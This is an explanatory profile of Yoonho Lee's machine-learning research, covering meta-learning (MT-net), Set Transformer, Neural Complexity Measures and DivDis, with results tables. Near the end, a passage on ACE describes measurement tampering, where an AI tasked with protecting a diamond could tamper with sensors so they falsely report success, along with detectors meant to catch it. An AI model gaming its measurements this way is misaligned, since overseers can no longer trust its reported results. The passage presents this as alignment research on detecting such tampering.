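# Yoonho Lee: from meta-learning research in Korea to a Stanford PhD with Chelsea Finn

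## Education, career and the first research on meta-learning

Yoonho Lee (이윤호) is a machine-learning researcher from South Korea and, as of 2026, a final-year PhD student in computer science at Stanford University, advised by Chelsea Finn, who runs Stanford's IRIS lab. Much of Lee's work is about adapting models to tasks or data that differ from their training examples, usually with little new data. Lee's first paper, from 2018, approached this through meta-learning, which means training a model across many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Later work includes Set Transformer, a neural network that takes whole sets as input, and DivDis, a method for data that several different rules fit equally well. Lee's most recent work is on improving AI systems through written feedback.

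### Career

Lee took an undergraduate degree in mathematics and then a master's in computer science at POSTECH, a science and engineering university in Pohang, where Seungjin Choi was the master's adviser. POSTECH catalogues the August 2018 master's thesis, *Gradient-based Meta-learning with Learned Layerwise Metric and Subspace*, under Lee's Korean name as 이 (2018). Its abstract is nearly the same as that of Lee and Choi's paper of the same title, which appeared that summer at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. A preprint of the paper had been out since January under a slightly different title. This work is the earliest publication listed under *Yoonho Lee 0001* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography that has a separate entry for a namesake at KAIST, another Korean university.

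Lee then did alternative military service at two companies, first Kakao, the internet company behind South Korea's dominant messaging app, and then AITRICS, a medical-AI company in Seoul. South Korea lets some science and engineering graduates work at approved companies instead of serving in the army. The exact dates of Lee's jobs are not public, but the affiliations on Lee's papers narrow them down. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (Kim and Lee, 2019), a paper on answering questions about images, lists Lee at Kakao in May 2019. *Deep Amortized Clustering* (Juho Lee, Lee and Teh, 2019) still lists Kakao that September. *Neural Complexity Measures* (Lee, Juho Lee and colleagues, 2020) lists AITRICS in August 2020.

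In July 2021, Lee listed only AITRICS as an affiliation in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (Seo, Lee and Kwak, 2021). Three months later, Lee listed both AITRICS and Stanford in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021). The year Lee started the PhD is not public either, but it probably began in autumn 2021.

Lee's homepage, as saved in June 2026, lists support from OpenAI and the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies (KFAS), along with plans to look for academic and industry jobs in early 2027. KFAS was already funding Lee in the second year of the PhD. The OpenAI support is newer, and Lee does not name the programme that provides it. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated 31 August 2026 with Finn among the co-authors, still lists Lee's affiliation as Stanford.

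Lee's connection to Finn's work predates the PhD. In 2017 Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), and Lee's first paper was an attempt to improve on it. Most of the paper's experiments ran on a modified copy of Finn's code.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how the loss would change if its weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. The size of the step depends on a constant called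 the learning rate or step size, usually written α.

Fine-tuning means continuing gradient descent on new data with an already trained network. This tends to work well with thousands of new examples, but it can fail badly in few-shot learning, where there are only a handful, often one to twenty. In one standard test, a model has to sort photographs into five unfamiliar categories after seeing a single example of each. Guessing gets 20% right, and a plain fine-tuning baseline got 28.86% in Lee and Choi's comparison.

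MAML keeps gradient descent and changes the place it starts from. The aim is a set of starting weights, θ, from which a few steps suffice for a new task. Training has two nested updates. In the inner one, the network meets a task and takes an ordinary gradient step on that task's few training examples:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; the task's training examples)

The outer update then measures how well the adapted weights θ′ do on other examples from the same task, adds up this loss over a batch of tasks, and moves the *starting* weights so as to reduce it:

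θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′; the task's test examples)

Here β is a second learning rate. The outer update takes the gradient with respect to θ, but the loss is computed at θ′, so backpropagation has to go through the inner step. The outer loop therefore optimizes for weights that perform well after adaptation, largely regardless of how well they perform before it.

A toy case with one weight shows how different those two goals can be. Task A has the loss ½θ², so its best weight is 0. Task B has the loss ½·9·(θ − 10)², so its best weight is 10 and its slope is nine times as steep at the same distance from the optimum. Minimising the sum of the two losses gives θ = 9, close to task B's optimum. MAML would instead minimise the total loss after one gradient step, which gives θ = 1 when α = 0.1. From θ = 1, the step moves the weight to 0.9 for task A and 9.1 for task B, and the total loss is about 4.1.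 From θ = 9, the step for task A only reaches 8.1, and the total is about 32.9. MAML can start far from task B's optimum because a single step covers most of the distance.

MAML lets every weight change for every task and uses the same step size α for all of them. Lee and Choi wanted to learn both settings instead. Tasks in a family often differ in only a few ways. Sine waves, for example, can be described by three numbers (height, frequency and phase), while even the small network in Lee and Choi's experiments had more than 1,600 weights. If all of those weights change in response to ten noisy examples, most of the changes are probably useless or harmful.

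### How the MT-net works

Lee and Choi built their method in two stages. The first, the T-net, learns how far to adapt in each direction. The second, the MT-net ("mask transformation network"), also learns which directions to allow.

An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights, A. A T-net writes that matrix as a product of two:

y = TWx, with A = TW

This changes how the layer learns without adding to what it can compute, because the product TW is just another matrix. The outer loop trains both T and the starting value of W across tasks. When the layer adapts to a new task, the inner gradient step updates only W, and T stays fixed.

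To see the effect, write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix A. A plain layer would take the step A − αG, and its output would move from y to y − αGx. In the T-net, the chain rule of calculus makes the gradient with respect to W equal to TᵀG, where Tᵀ is T with rows and columns swapped. The new W is therefore W − αTᵀG. Multiplying by T again to get the output yields

y′ = y − α(TTᵀ)Gx

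So T affects the step twice, once when the gradient passes back to W and once when the change in W passes forward to the output. The matrix TTᵀ stretches the step in some directions, shrinks it in others and can also turn it. The step is steepest descent under a learned measure of distance, the "learned metric" in the paper's title, which counts some changes to the output as shorter than others.

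If a layer has two outputs and T is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, then TTᵀ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. When α is 0.1 and Gx is (1, 1), plain gradient descent changes the outputs by (−0.1, −0.1), and the T-net changes them by (−0.4, −0.1), moving the first output four times as far.

The MT-net adds a mask M, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as W, to the inner update:

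W′ = W − α M ⊙ ∇L

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the gradient is with respect to W. Each row of M is either all ones or all zeros, so each row of W is either updated as a whole or left unchanged. In the example, a zero in the second row of M makes the change (−0.4, 0), so the first output still adapts to the new task while the second does not change.

Without T, a mask could only free or freeze individual outputs, because row j of W feeds only output j. With two outputs, the possible changes would be limited to the "axis-aligned" subspaces, meaning along the horizontal axis, along the vertical axis, anywhere in the plane, or nowhere. If a family of tasks needed both outputs to rise and fall together, the useful direction would be the diagonal, and no mask alone could allow changes in that direction while preventing all others.

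T makes this easy. If T has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the second row of W is frozen, a new task can change only the first entry of Wx, and T copies that change equally into both outputs. Even if Gx is (1, 0), so that the loss depends on the first output alone, the outputs still move together, by (−0.1, −0.1). Lee and Choi prove more generally that for any subspace of a layer's outputs, some choice of T, W and mask confines adaptation to exactly that subspace without altering what the layer computes before adaptation. A second proposition extends this to any metric within the subspace. Both results concern one layer and one fixed input, and they guarantee only that suitable values exist, so whether training finds them has to be tested by experiment.

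There remains the problem of learning the mask. Each row has a number ζ, and the chance that the row is switched on is e^ζ / (e^ζ + 1). At ζ = 0, where training starts, this is one half; at ζ = 3 it is about 95%. The network draws a fresh mask for each task. But the outcome of a coin flip has no slope, since a tiny change in ζ usually leaves the result as it was, and gradient descent needs a slope. Lee and Choi used a known workaround called the Gumbel-Softmax estimator. It replaces the flip with a smooth formula,

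m = e^((ζ + g₁)/c) / (e^((ζ + g₁)/c) + e^(g₂/c))

in which g₁ and g₂ are random numbers from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and c is a "temperature". All the randomness now sits in g₁ and g₂, so the result varies smoothly with ζ and the outer loop can adjust ζ like any other weight. As c approaches zero, m approaches a clean zero or one. Lee and Choi set c to 1, at which the formula gives fractions in between, so in practice the rows have dimmers more than switches.

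### What the experiments found in 2018

The first test was a toy problem that earlier meta-learning papers had used. Each task is a sine wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5, a frequency between 0.8 and 1.2 and a random phase. The network gets a few points on the curve and has to predict others. Lee and Choi meta-trained with ten points per task, then tested with five, ten and twenty. MAML's mean squared errors were 1.07, 0.71 and 0.50, and the MT-net's were 0.76, 0.49 and 0.33, roughly a third lower each time.

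The closest competing method was Meta-SGD, which learns a separate step size for every weight along with the starting point. Its errors were 0.88, 0.53 and 0.35, and at ten and twenty points the gap to the MT-net is smaller than the margins of error. Lee and Choi took the MAML and Meta-SGD figures from the Meta-SGD paper. They also tested their own method with parts removed. With ten points, T without a mask gave 0.56 and a mask without T gave 0.60, so each part helps and the two together do better than either alone. A finer mask, with one switch for every weight, gave 0.51, which was no better than the mask that switches whole rows.

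The more striking result, in my reading of these numbers, concerns the step size.

 Lee and Choi reran the ten-point test with values of α spread over five orders of magnitude:

| Step size α | MAML | T-net | MT-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 171.92 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 5.81 | 4.15 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.0001 | 2.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

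A network that always outputs zero would have an error of about 4.25 on these tasks. By that standard, no method works at α = 10, where MAML's error explodes and the T-net and MT-net learn almost nothing. From α = 1 down to 0.0001, the MT-net's error stays between 0.49 and 0.72, while MAML does well only in the middle of the range. Lee and Choi credit the matrix T, which can grow or shrink to compensate for a badly chosen α. The table supports this explanation for small steps, where the T-net does well without the mask. At α = 1, the T-net fails and the MT-net succeeds, so the mask must also help.

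Lee and Choi also tested whether the mask adjusts to the difficulty of the tasks. They trained separate MT-nets on constants, straight lines and parabolas, which are defined by one, two and three numbers respectively. The share of weights selected for updating rose from constants to lines to parabolas. Nothing in the training objective rewards a small share. Lee and Choi's explanation is that gradients from ten examples are noisy, so updating a weight unnecessarily adds error on average, and the outer loop learns to keep that weight fixed. That seems plausible, though three families of simple curves are weak evidence for a general rule about complexity.

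They then ran harder tests on images, using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and miniImageNet, a small subset of the photographs in ImageNet. In both, the model sees one labelled example of each new class and then classifies further images. On Omniglot with five classes, the MT-net scored 99.5%, MAML 98.7% and Meta-SGD 99.53%, all too close to 100% to distinguish the methods well. With twenty classes, the MT-net scored 96.2% and MAML 95.8%.

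On miniImageNet with five classes, the scores were lower and the differences larger: 51.70% for the MT-net, 50.86% for the T-net, 50.47% for Meta-SGD and 48.70% for MAML. Each figure has a margin of about 1.8 points either way, so the MT-net's three-point gain over MAML is suggestive, and its lead over Meta-SGD could easily be chance. Lee and Choi compared only networks of similar capacity, and they noted that a method with a more powerful network had already reached 57.02%. The MT-net's extra components also slow each training step. On Omniglot, 40,000 steps took 7 hours 19 minutes, against 5 hours 14 minutes for MAML, although the MT-net needed fewer steps to converge.

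Gradient-based meta-learning later lost its central place in few-shot learning, as large pretrained models could handle many new tasks with a few examples in the prompt or with ordinary fine-tuning. By June 2026, Lee was arguing that systems that learn during use must go "beyond fast local adaptation", the kind of adaptation that MAML and the MT-net were designed to provide.

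## Set Transformer and research at Korean companies

The training examples in a few-shot task, such as five labelled photographs, form a set, so their order has no meaning. The order doesn't affect MAML or the MT-net because their inner step uses a loss summed over the examples. But a network that takes all the examples as input at once needs an architecture that ignores order, and Lee's next paper proposed one.

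*Set Transformer* appeared as a preprint in October 2018 and at ICML the following year. Juho Lee, then at the University of Oxford and AITRICS, is the first of its six authors, and Yoonho Lee, then at Kakao, is the second. The other authors were Jungtaek Kim and Seungjin Choi at POSTECH, and Adam Kosiorek and Yee Whye Teh at Oxford. Juho Lee and Yoonho Lee have six more papers together on dblp, up to 2022.

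### What pooling loses

A network that takes sets as input must give the same output for every ordering of the elements, a property called permutation invariance, and must accept sets of any size. An ordinary feed-forward network does neither, because it has a fixed number of inputs with separate weights for each. A recurrent network processes elements one at a time, so it can handle any number of them, but its output depends on their order.

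Deep Sets, a 2017 design by Zaheer and colleagues, meets both requirements:

output = ρ(pool(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)))

The network φ turns each element into a vector, the pooling step takes the sum, average or maximum of these vectors, and a second network ρ turns the result into an answer. If the pooling step is a sum and φ and ρ are flexible enough, this form can represent any permutation-invariant function.

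A Deep Sets network can still be hard to train, because φ processes each element without any information about the others. Suppose the task is to count the different characters in a set of handwritten ones. This requires checking which images show the same character, but φ cannot compare images. The sum of its outputs therefore has to contain enough detail about every image for ρ to find the duplicates. The same problem arises in clustering, where the network can learn to divide the plane into regions but has to use the same division for every dataset, wherever the clusters lie. *Graph Set Transformer* (2026) still gives this loss of information about relationships as the main limitation of Deep Sets.

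### How Set Transformer works

Set Transformer replaces both φ and the pooling step with attention, the operation at the heart of the transformers used for language. Attention multiplies each element by three learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one element's query with another's key is a score for how relevant the second element is to the first. The output for an element is an average of all the values, weighted by these scores:

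Att(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. If an element's scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. With values of 10, 4 and 4, the output is about 8.7. Listing the three elements in another order doesn't change the output, since a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Language transformers add information about each word's position, and Set Transformer leaves this out.

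The basic unit, MAB(X, Y), takes its queries from X and its keys and values from Y. It runs several attention operations in parallel, usually four in these experiments, then applies a small feed-forward network to each element separately. All three parts of Set Transformer are built from this unit.

The *set attention block* applies it to a single set:

SAB(X) = MAB(X, X)

Each element's new vector contains information about every other element. One block captures relations between pairs, and a stack of blocks can capture relations among larger groups. The drawback is that n elements require n² comparisons.

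The *induced set attention block* avoids most of these comparisons by going through m learned vectors I, called inducing points:

H = MAB(I, X)

ISAB(X) = MAB(X, H)

In the first step, each of the m points takes a weighted average over all n elements, which produces m summaries of the set. In the second, each of the n elements takes a weighted average over the m summaries. Each step needs nm comparisons, so the total is 2nm. For 1,000 elements and 16 inducing points, that is 32,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000,000 for the full block. Doubling the set doubles the number of comparisons in the induced block and quadruples it in the full one. In a timing test on a single GPU, the full block ran out of memory on sets of more than 2,000 elements.

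In exchange for this saving, elements can affect each other only through the m summaries. Gobbi, Atienza and colleagues (2026) explain in *InducedTFMs* that the n × n table of interactions therefore has rank at most m, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same m rows.

The third part, *pooling by multihead attention*, turns the encoded set Z into a fixed number of outputs. It uses k learned "seed" vectors S as the source of the queries:

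PMA(Z) = MAB(S, Z)

One seed is enough for a single answer. To find four clusters, Juho Lee and colleagues used four seeds, then applied a set attention block to the four outputs so that no two would describe the same cluster. Plain averaging is a special case of attention, because a query of all zeros gives every element the same score and therefore the same weight.

Juho Lee and colleagues prove that Set Transformer, like Deep Sets, can approximate any permutation-invariant function. But their proof disables the attention between elements and relies on the Deep Sets result, so any evidence that attention improves on Deep Sets has to come from the experiments.

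### Where attention helped and where it did not

The experiments compare networks with attention in the encoder, in the pooling step, in both or in neither. Three of the tasks show the pattern most clearly:

| Encoder | Pooling | Distinct characters (accuracy) | Gaussian clusters (log-likelihood) | Image clusters (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each element alone | Average | 43.8% | −2.00 | 0.56 |
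| Each element alone | Learned seeds | 45.7% | −1.67 | 0.76 |
| Attention | Average | 56.6% | −1.68 | 0.58 |
| Attention | Learned seeds | 60.4% | −1.51 | 0.90 |

In the first task, the network counts the different characters in a set of six to ten Omniglot images. The test characters never appear in training. Always guessing the same number would be right about 13% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from attention in the encoder, as expected for a task that requires comparing images with each other. Even an induced block with a single inducing point did better than either network without encoder attention.

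In the second, each dataset has 100 to 500 points on a plane, drawn from four Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. The usual way to recover the clusters is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting the clusters. The network instead has to output the clusters' centres, widths and proportions in one pass. The score is the average log-likelihood per point, where higher is better, and the true parameters score −1.47. The best Deep Sets variant scored −1.76. Set Transformer with 16 inducing points scored −1.50, slightly better than with full attention. One EM step then raised its score to −1.45, higher than that of the true parameters. This is possible because a small sample rarely matches the distribution it came from, so other parameters can fit it better.

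The third task repeats the clustering with photographs from four classes of CIFAR-100, an image collection, with each photograph reduced to 512 numbers. The score for agreement with the true classes is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. The version with 16 inducing points scored 0.92, about the same as EM run to convergence (0.915). Here the seeds matter much more than attention in the encoder, probably because the four outputs have to divide the data among them.

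The other tests were less favourable. When the task was to find the largest of up to ten numbers between 0 and 100, Set Transformer had an average error of 0.21, against 0.14 for a network with max-pooling. Max-pooling is designed to pick out the largest value, so the comparison with average pooling, whose error was 2.13, is more informative.

In the anomaly detection test, the network received eight photographs of faces. Seven shared two attributes, such as a hat and a smile, that the eighth lacked. Set Transformer scored 0.594, where chance is 0.5, and the best alternative without the new components scored 0.572. Juho Lee and colleagues call the margin significant, but all the methods scored close to chance.

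The full Set Transformer was less accurate than simpler models at sorting objects into 40 categories from large point clouds, which represent each object as a set of points in space. With 100 points per object, the full design was the most accurate, at 84.5%. With 5,000 points it reached 87.8%, below both induced attention with simple pooling (90.4%) and a network with no attention (89.3%). Juho Lee and colleagues suggest that large clouds already contain enough information for classification, so modelling how the points relate adds little.

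### Later work on sets, and current use

The same collaborators soon returned to clustering and small datasets. *Deep Amortized Clustering* and *Attentive Clustering Processes* (2020) both train networks to cluster data directly. Juho Lee's *Publications* page lists the first as a preprint, with an early version presented at a NeurIPS 2019 workshop. *Bootstrapping Neural Processes* (NeurIPS 2020) extends neural processes, which use meta-learning to infer a task's data distribution from its examples.

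The induced block is still in use in 2026, especially in tabular foundation models. These models take a table with some labelled rows and predict the missing labels in one pass, without training on that table. The block suits this problem well because row order doesn't matter and a table can have many thousands of rows. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses a set transformer to encode each column. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research model, does the same with induced blocks of 256 points. TabFM ranks first among tabular foundation models with default settings on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. But the induced blocks contain only 3.3 million of its roughly 409 million weights, and the stage that makes the predictions uses full attention across rows.

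Gobbi and colleagues went further and used induced attention across both rows and columns. With equal training budgets, their model was about as accurate as a TabICLv2 reimplementation and 30 times as fast on narrow tables of 640,000 rows. But a slower model with full attention in both directions beat it in nearly four out of five comparisons, so relying on the m summaries can hurt performance substantially. *STAR-XPC* (2026) uses the whole Set Transformer, including seed pooling, to predict how much X-ray energy passes through polymer composites.

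### Predicting the gap between training and test error

Lee's main first-author project in this period was *Neural Complexity Measures*, presented at NeurIPS 2020. The co-authors were Juho Lee, Sung Ju Hwang and Eunho Yang, all at both AITRICS and KAIST, and Choi, by then at the company BARO AI.

The paper is about the generalization gap, the difference between a network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Researchers had proposed many formulas for a network's "complexity" meant to predict this gap, but they were often inconsistent with basic facts, such as that larger networks tend to generalize better. Lee and colleagues instead trained a second network, called NC, to predict the gap from examples.

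The method alternates between two stages. First, an ordinary network h trains on a task, and the system stores snapshots of its data, its predictions and the gap at that moment. Then NC trains on the stored snapshots to predict the gap. Its predictions feed back into the training of further networks as a regularizer, a penalty that discourages overfitting:

regularized loss = training loss + λ · NC(h)

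The weight λ starts at 0 and rises to 1. If NC's prediction were exact, the regularized loss at λ = 1 would equal the loss on new data, which is what one wants to minimise. The feedback also tests whether lowering the predicted gap makes networks generalize better, since lowering the value of a formula that only correlates with the gap may not.

NC takes as input the training examples, additional unlabeled inputs, and h's predictions on both. It uses attention to relate the unlabeled inputs to the training examples and averages the results, so the order of the data again doesn't matter. Because NC never uses h's weights, the same NC model can regularize networks with other architectures. When there is only one dataset, Lee and colleagues create many tasks by randomly splitting its training data into training and validation sets.

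On sine waves with ten training points, NC's predictions closely matched the true gap (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). After 16 training steps, the test loss was 2.93 with NC, 4.05 without a regularizer, and at least 4.00 with each of the other regularizers. The predictions stayed accurate for networks with different learning rates and activation functions, but were less accurate for networks much larger than those NC had trained on.

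The test on full image datasets gave more mixed results. Each entry is the test accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | No regularizer | Best other regularizer | NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.31 | 98.57 | 99.03 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 88.21 | 89.50 | 89.74 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 91.12 | 91.40 | 96.30 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.23 | 94.88 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 79.76 | 80.92 | 81.15 |

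NC has the highest score on four of the five datasets, but its leads on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 are within the margins of error. On SVHN, all three other regularizers beat it. Its lead is much larger on KMNIST, where its error rate is 3.7%, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

Lee and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs extra inputs during training, and they had not yet tried it on a dataset as large as ImageNet. The method also assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution, so the gap it predicts does not include the further error that arises when the two differ.

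## Models that learn the wrong rule: the early Stanford work

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One reason models fail under such shifts is that the training data often doesn't determine which rule the model should learn. Lee's early work at Stanford dealt with this problem.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrated the problem with a classifier that tells cows from camels. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could learn to recognise the animals or the backgrounds, and either rule would classify every training photograph correctly. Holding back some of the photographs as a test wouldn't show which rule the network had learned, because the two rules give different answers only on something like a cow in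 the desert.

Data like this is underspecified, meaning that several rules fit it equally well. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not in general. Similarly, in one large collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier that learns to detect the drain will do well on those images and badly on untreated patients.

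Ordinary training produces a single rule, usually based on the most obvious feature. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, since they all tend to rely on the same simple features.

### How DivDis works

DivDis learns several rules first and chooses between them later. It uses one neural network with several output layers, or "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. Training needs two datasets: labelled examples from the original setting and unlabelled examples from the new one. In the animal case, the unlabelled photographs would include some cows on sand and camels on grass. The loss has three parts:

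loss = Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

The first part is the usual classification loss, which makes every head fit the labelled data. The second applies to each pair of heads and uses only the unlabelled data. It is their mutual information, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

Here ŷᵢ is head i's answer, and D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The formula compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent.

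Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time. The two heads' answers are then independent, so the penalty is zero. If both heads classify by the background, they always agree, and the penalty is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way choice.

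Mutual information penalises two heads that always give opposite answers as heavily as two that always agree, because in both cases one head's answer can be predicted from the other's. Rewarding disagreement directly would be simpler, but a head could then give the opposite of the other head's answer on every unlabelled photograph while still relying on the same feature.

A head could also get the mutual information down to zero by labelling every unlabelled photograph "cow". The third part of the loss discourages this by comparing how often the head assigns each label with an expected frequency, which can come from the labelled data. A training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch from each dataset.

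The second stage picks a head, and this takes new information. Usually DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, a person labels a few of them (16 in most of the experiments), and the most accurate head wins. The person can also label a random sample, even before training starts, but this takes more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that with N heads,

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

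random labels are enough to find the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. If there are two heads and their error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels give 95% certainty. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, because the labels only have to decide between a few finished rules. Lee later described DivDis in much the same way, as learning by choosing among models and so working at a higher level than individual examples.

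The third option needs no new labels. A visualisation tool called Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, so a person can check which head relies on the right part. Lee and colleagues tried this on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. A single training image was enough to show that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

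### What the experiments found

The main tests used data in which the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly. Waterbirds, for example, is a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Lee and colleagues removed every training image in which the bird and background didn't match. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst:

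| Rule to learn | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Best earlier robustness method | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

The 7.0% for ordinary training is far below the 50% expected from guessing, because a model that relies on the background misclassifies nearly every mismatched bird. DivDis did best in every test of this kind except the one involving wavy hair.

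The comparison somewhat favors DivDis, because the earlier methods need at least a few mismatched examples in training and make no use of unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues therefore expected them to fail here. A comparison with two separately trained networks is more informative. Even when the same selection stage picked the better of the two, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0%, so most of DivDis's gain must come from training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

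Where the shift arose naturally, the gains were smaller. On tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, DivDis detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative that also used unlabelled images. On the chest X-rays, the score for patients without a drain rose from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the original version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. An earlier method called JTT reached 81.1% when tuned with labels for the spurious feature, and 40.6% without them.

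DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the competing features don't always occur together. If the new photographs also showed cows only on grass, they would provide no signal for training the heads to learn different rules. The number of heads also matters. In a test with four features that all predicted the label, two heads did worse than four, and even with four heads the best accuracy on the hardest feature was 53.4%, barely above chance. DivDis also needs someone who knows which rule was intended.

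### Concept extrapolation and ACE

The DivDis paper is about image and text classifiers. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, connected its two stages to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. By then he was working on "concept extrapolation" at the startup Aligned AI. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a collection of writing on the subject, defines this as taking a concept or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one.

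In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described an AI that gets its reward from images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. The face and the word always appear together until the AI becomes able to change the text. At that point it should generate both possible meanings of its reward, instead of continuing with whichever it happened to learn. Armstrong used the DivDis terms "diversify" for generating the candidate meanings and "disambiguate" for choosing one. His own work concentrated on the first step, partly because it has to come first and partly because a concept such as liberty may have no clearly correct extension.

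In the AXRP interview, Armstrong also explained why unlabelled data matters so much. Suppose every training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also separate the classes. Only new images can show which of these features vary independently and so are worth treating as separate candidates.

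One reader of Armstrong's account was cautiously optimistic about generating the candidates but much less sure about choosing between them. With an image classifier, one can show a person some pictures and ask. The candidates inside an advanced AI may be abstract concepts far too complicated to show to anyone. The AI might work out how to ask if it were motivated to find out what the person wanted, but then the procedure could no longer check that motivation. I think this is a serious objection to relying on the second stage for advanced systems. The DivDis experiments don't address it, since a person could easily recognise all the features they used, such as backgrounds and lipstick.

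Armstrong later helped develop a competing method. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that DivDis makes a hidden assumption about the mix rate, which is how often the competing rules disagree in the new setting. In the example with equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, the mix rate is 50%, and the right pair of heads gets no penalty. If only 10% of the photographs showed an animal on the "wrong" background, the same two heads would agree 90% of the time and their mutual information would be about 0.53 bits, so DivDis would penalise the correct answer.

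ACE trains the heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled examples. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%. In each batch, ACE finds the 10% of unlabelled examples on which the heads already disagree most and trains them to disagree there with more confidence. It doesn't train them to agree or disagree on the rest.

Results on six datasets matched this reasoning. DivDis did best when the mix rate was 50% and got worse on either side. ACE with a bound of 10% beat every other method when the true rate was 10%, and ACE with a bound of 50% was the best at 50% and above but did poorly below that. On the original Waterbirds data, where some training images are mismatched, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE and 67.7% for DivDis, but the difference was within the margins of error. ACE was much better at recovering the other rule, with 90.7% accuracy on backgrounds compared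 with 72.9% for DivDis. Aligned AI partly funded the work and ACE is patent-pending, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Daniels and colleagues also tried both methods on a problem from language-model alignment called measurement tampering. Suppose an AI has to protect a diamond, and sensors report whether the diamond is safe. The AI could do the job or tamper with the sensors so that they report success. A detector is trained on cases where the measurements are trustworthy, then has to tell real successes from fake ones. "The diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" fit the training cases equally well, so the data is underspecified in the same way as in the cows and camels example.

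The tests used two datasets and language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. ACE outperformed DivDis on both datasets. A method that looks for evidence of tampering outperformed ACE, though ACE came within one percentage point of it on the diamond dataset. That method relies on several separate measurements, which ACE and DivDis don't use. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that their approach could be useful against an AI that never leaves traces of a failed attempt, though they didn't test this case. ACE is also sensitive to the chosen bound, and its heads can still disagree because of an irrelevant feature.

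### Adapting with a few labelled examples

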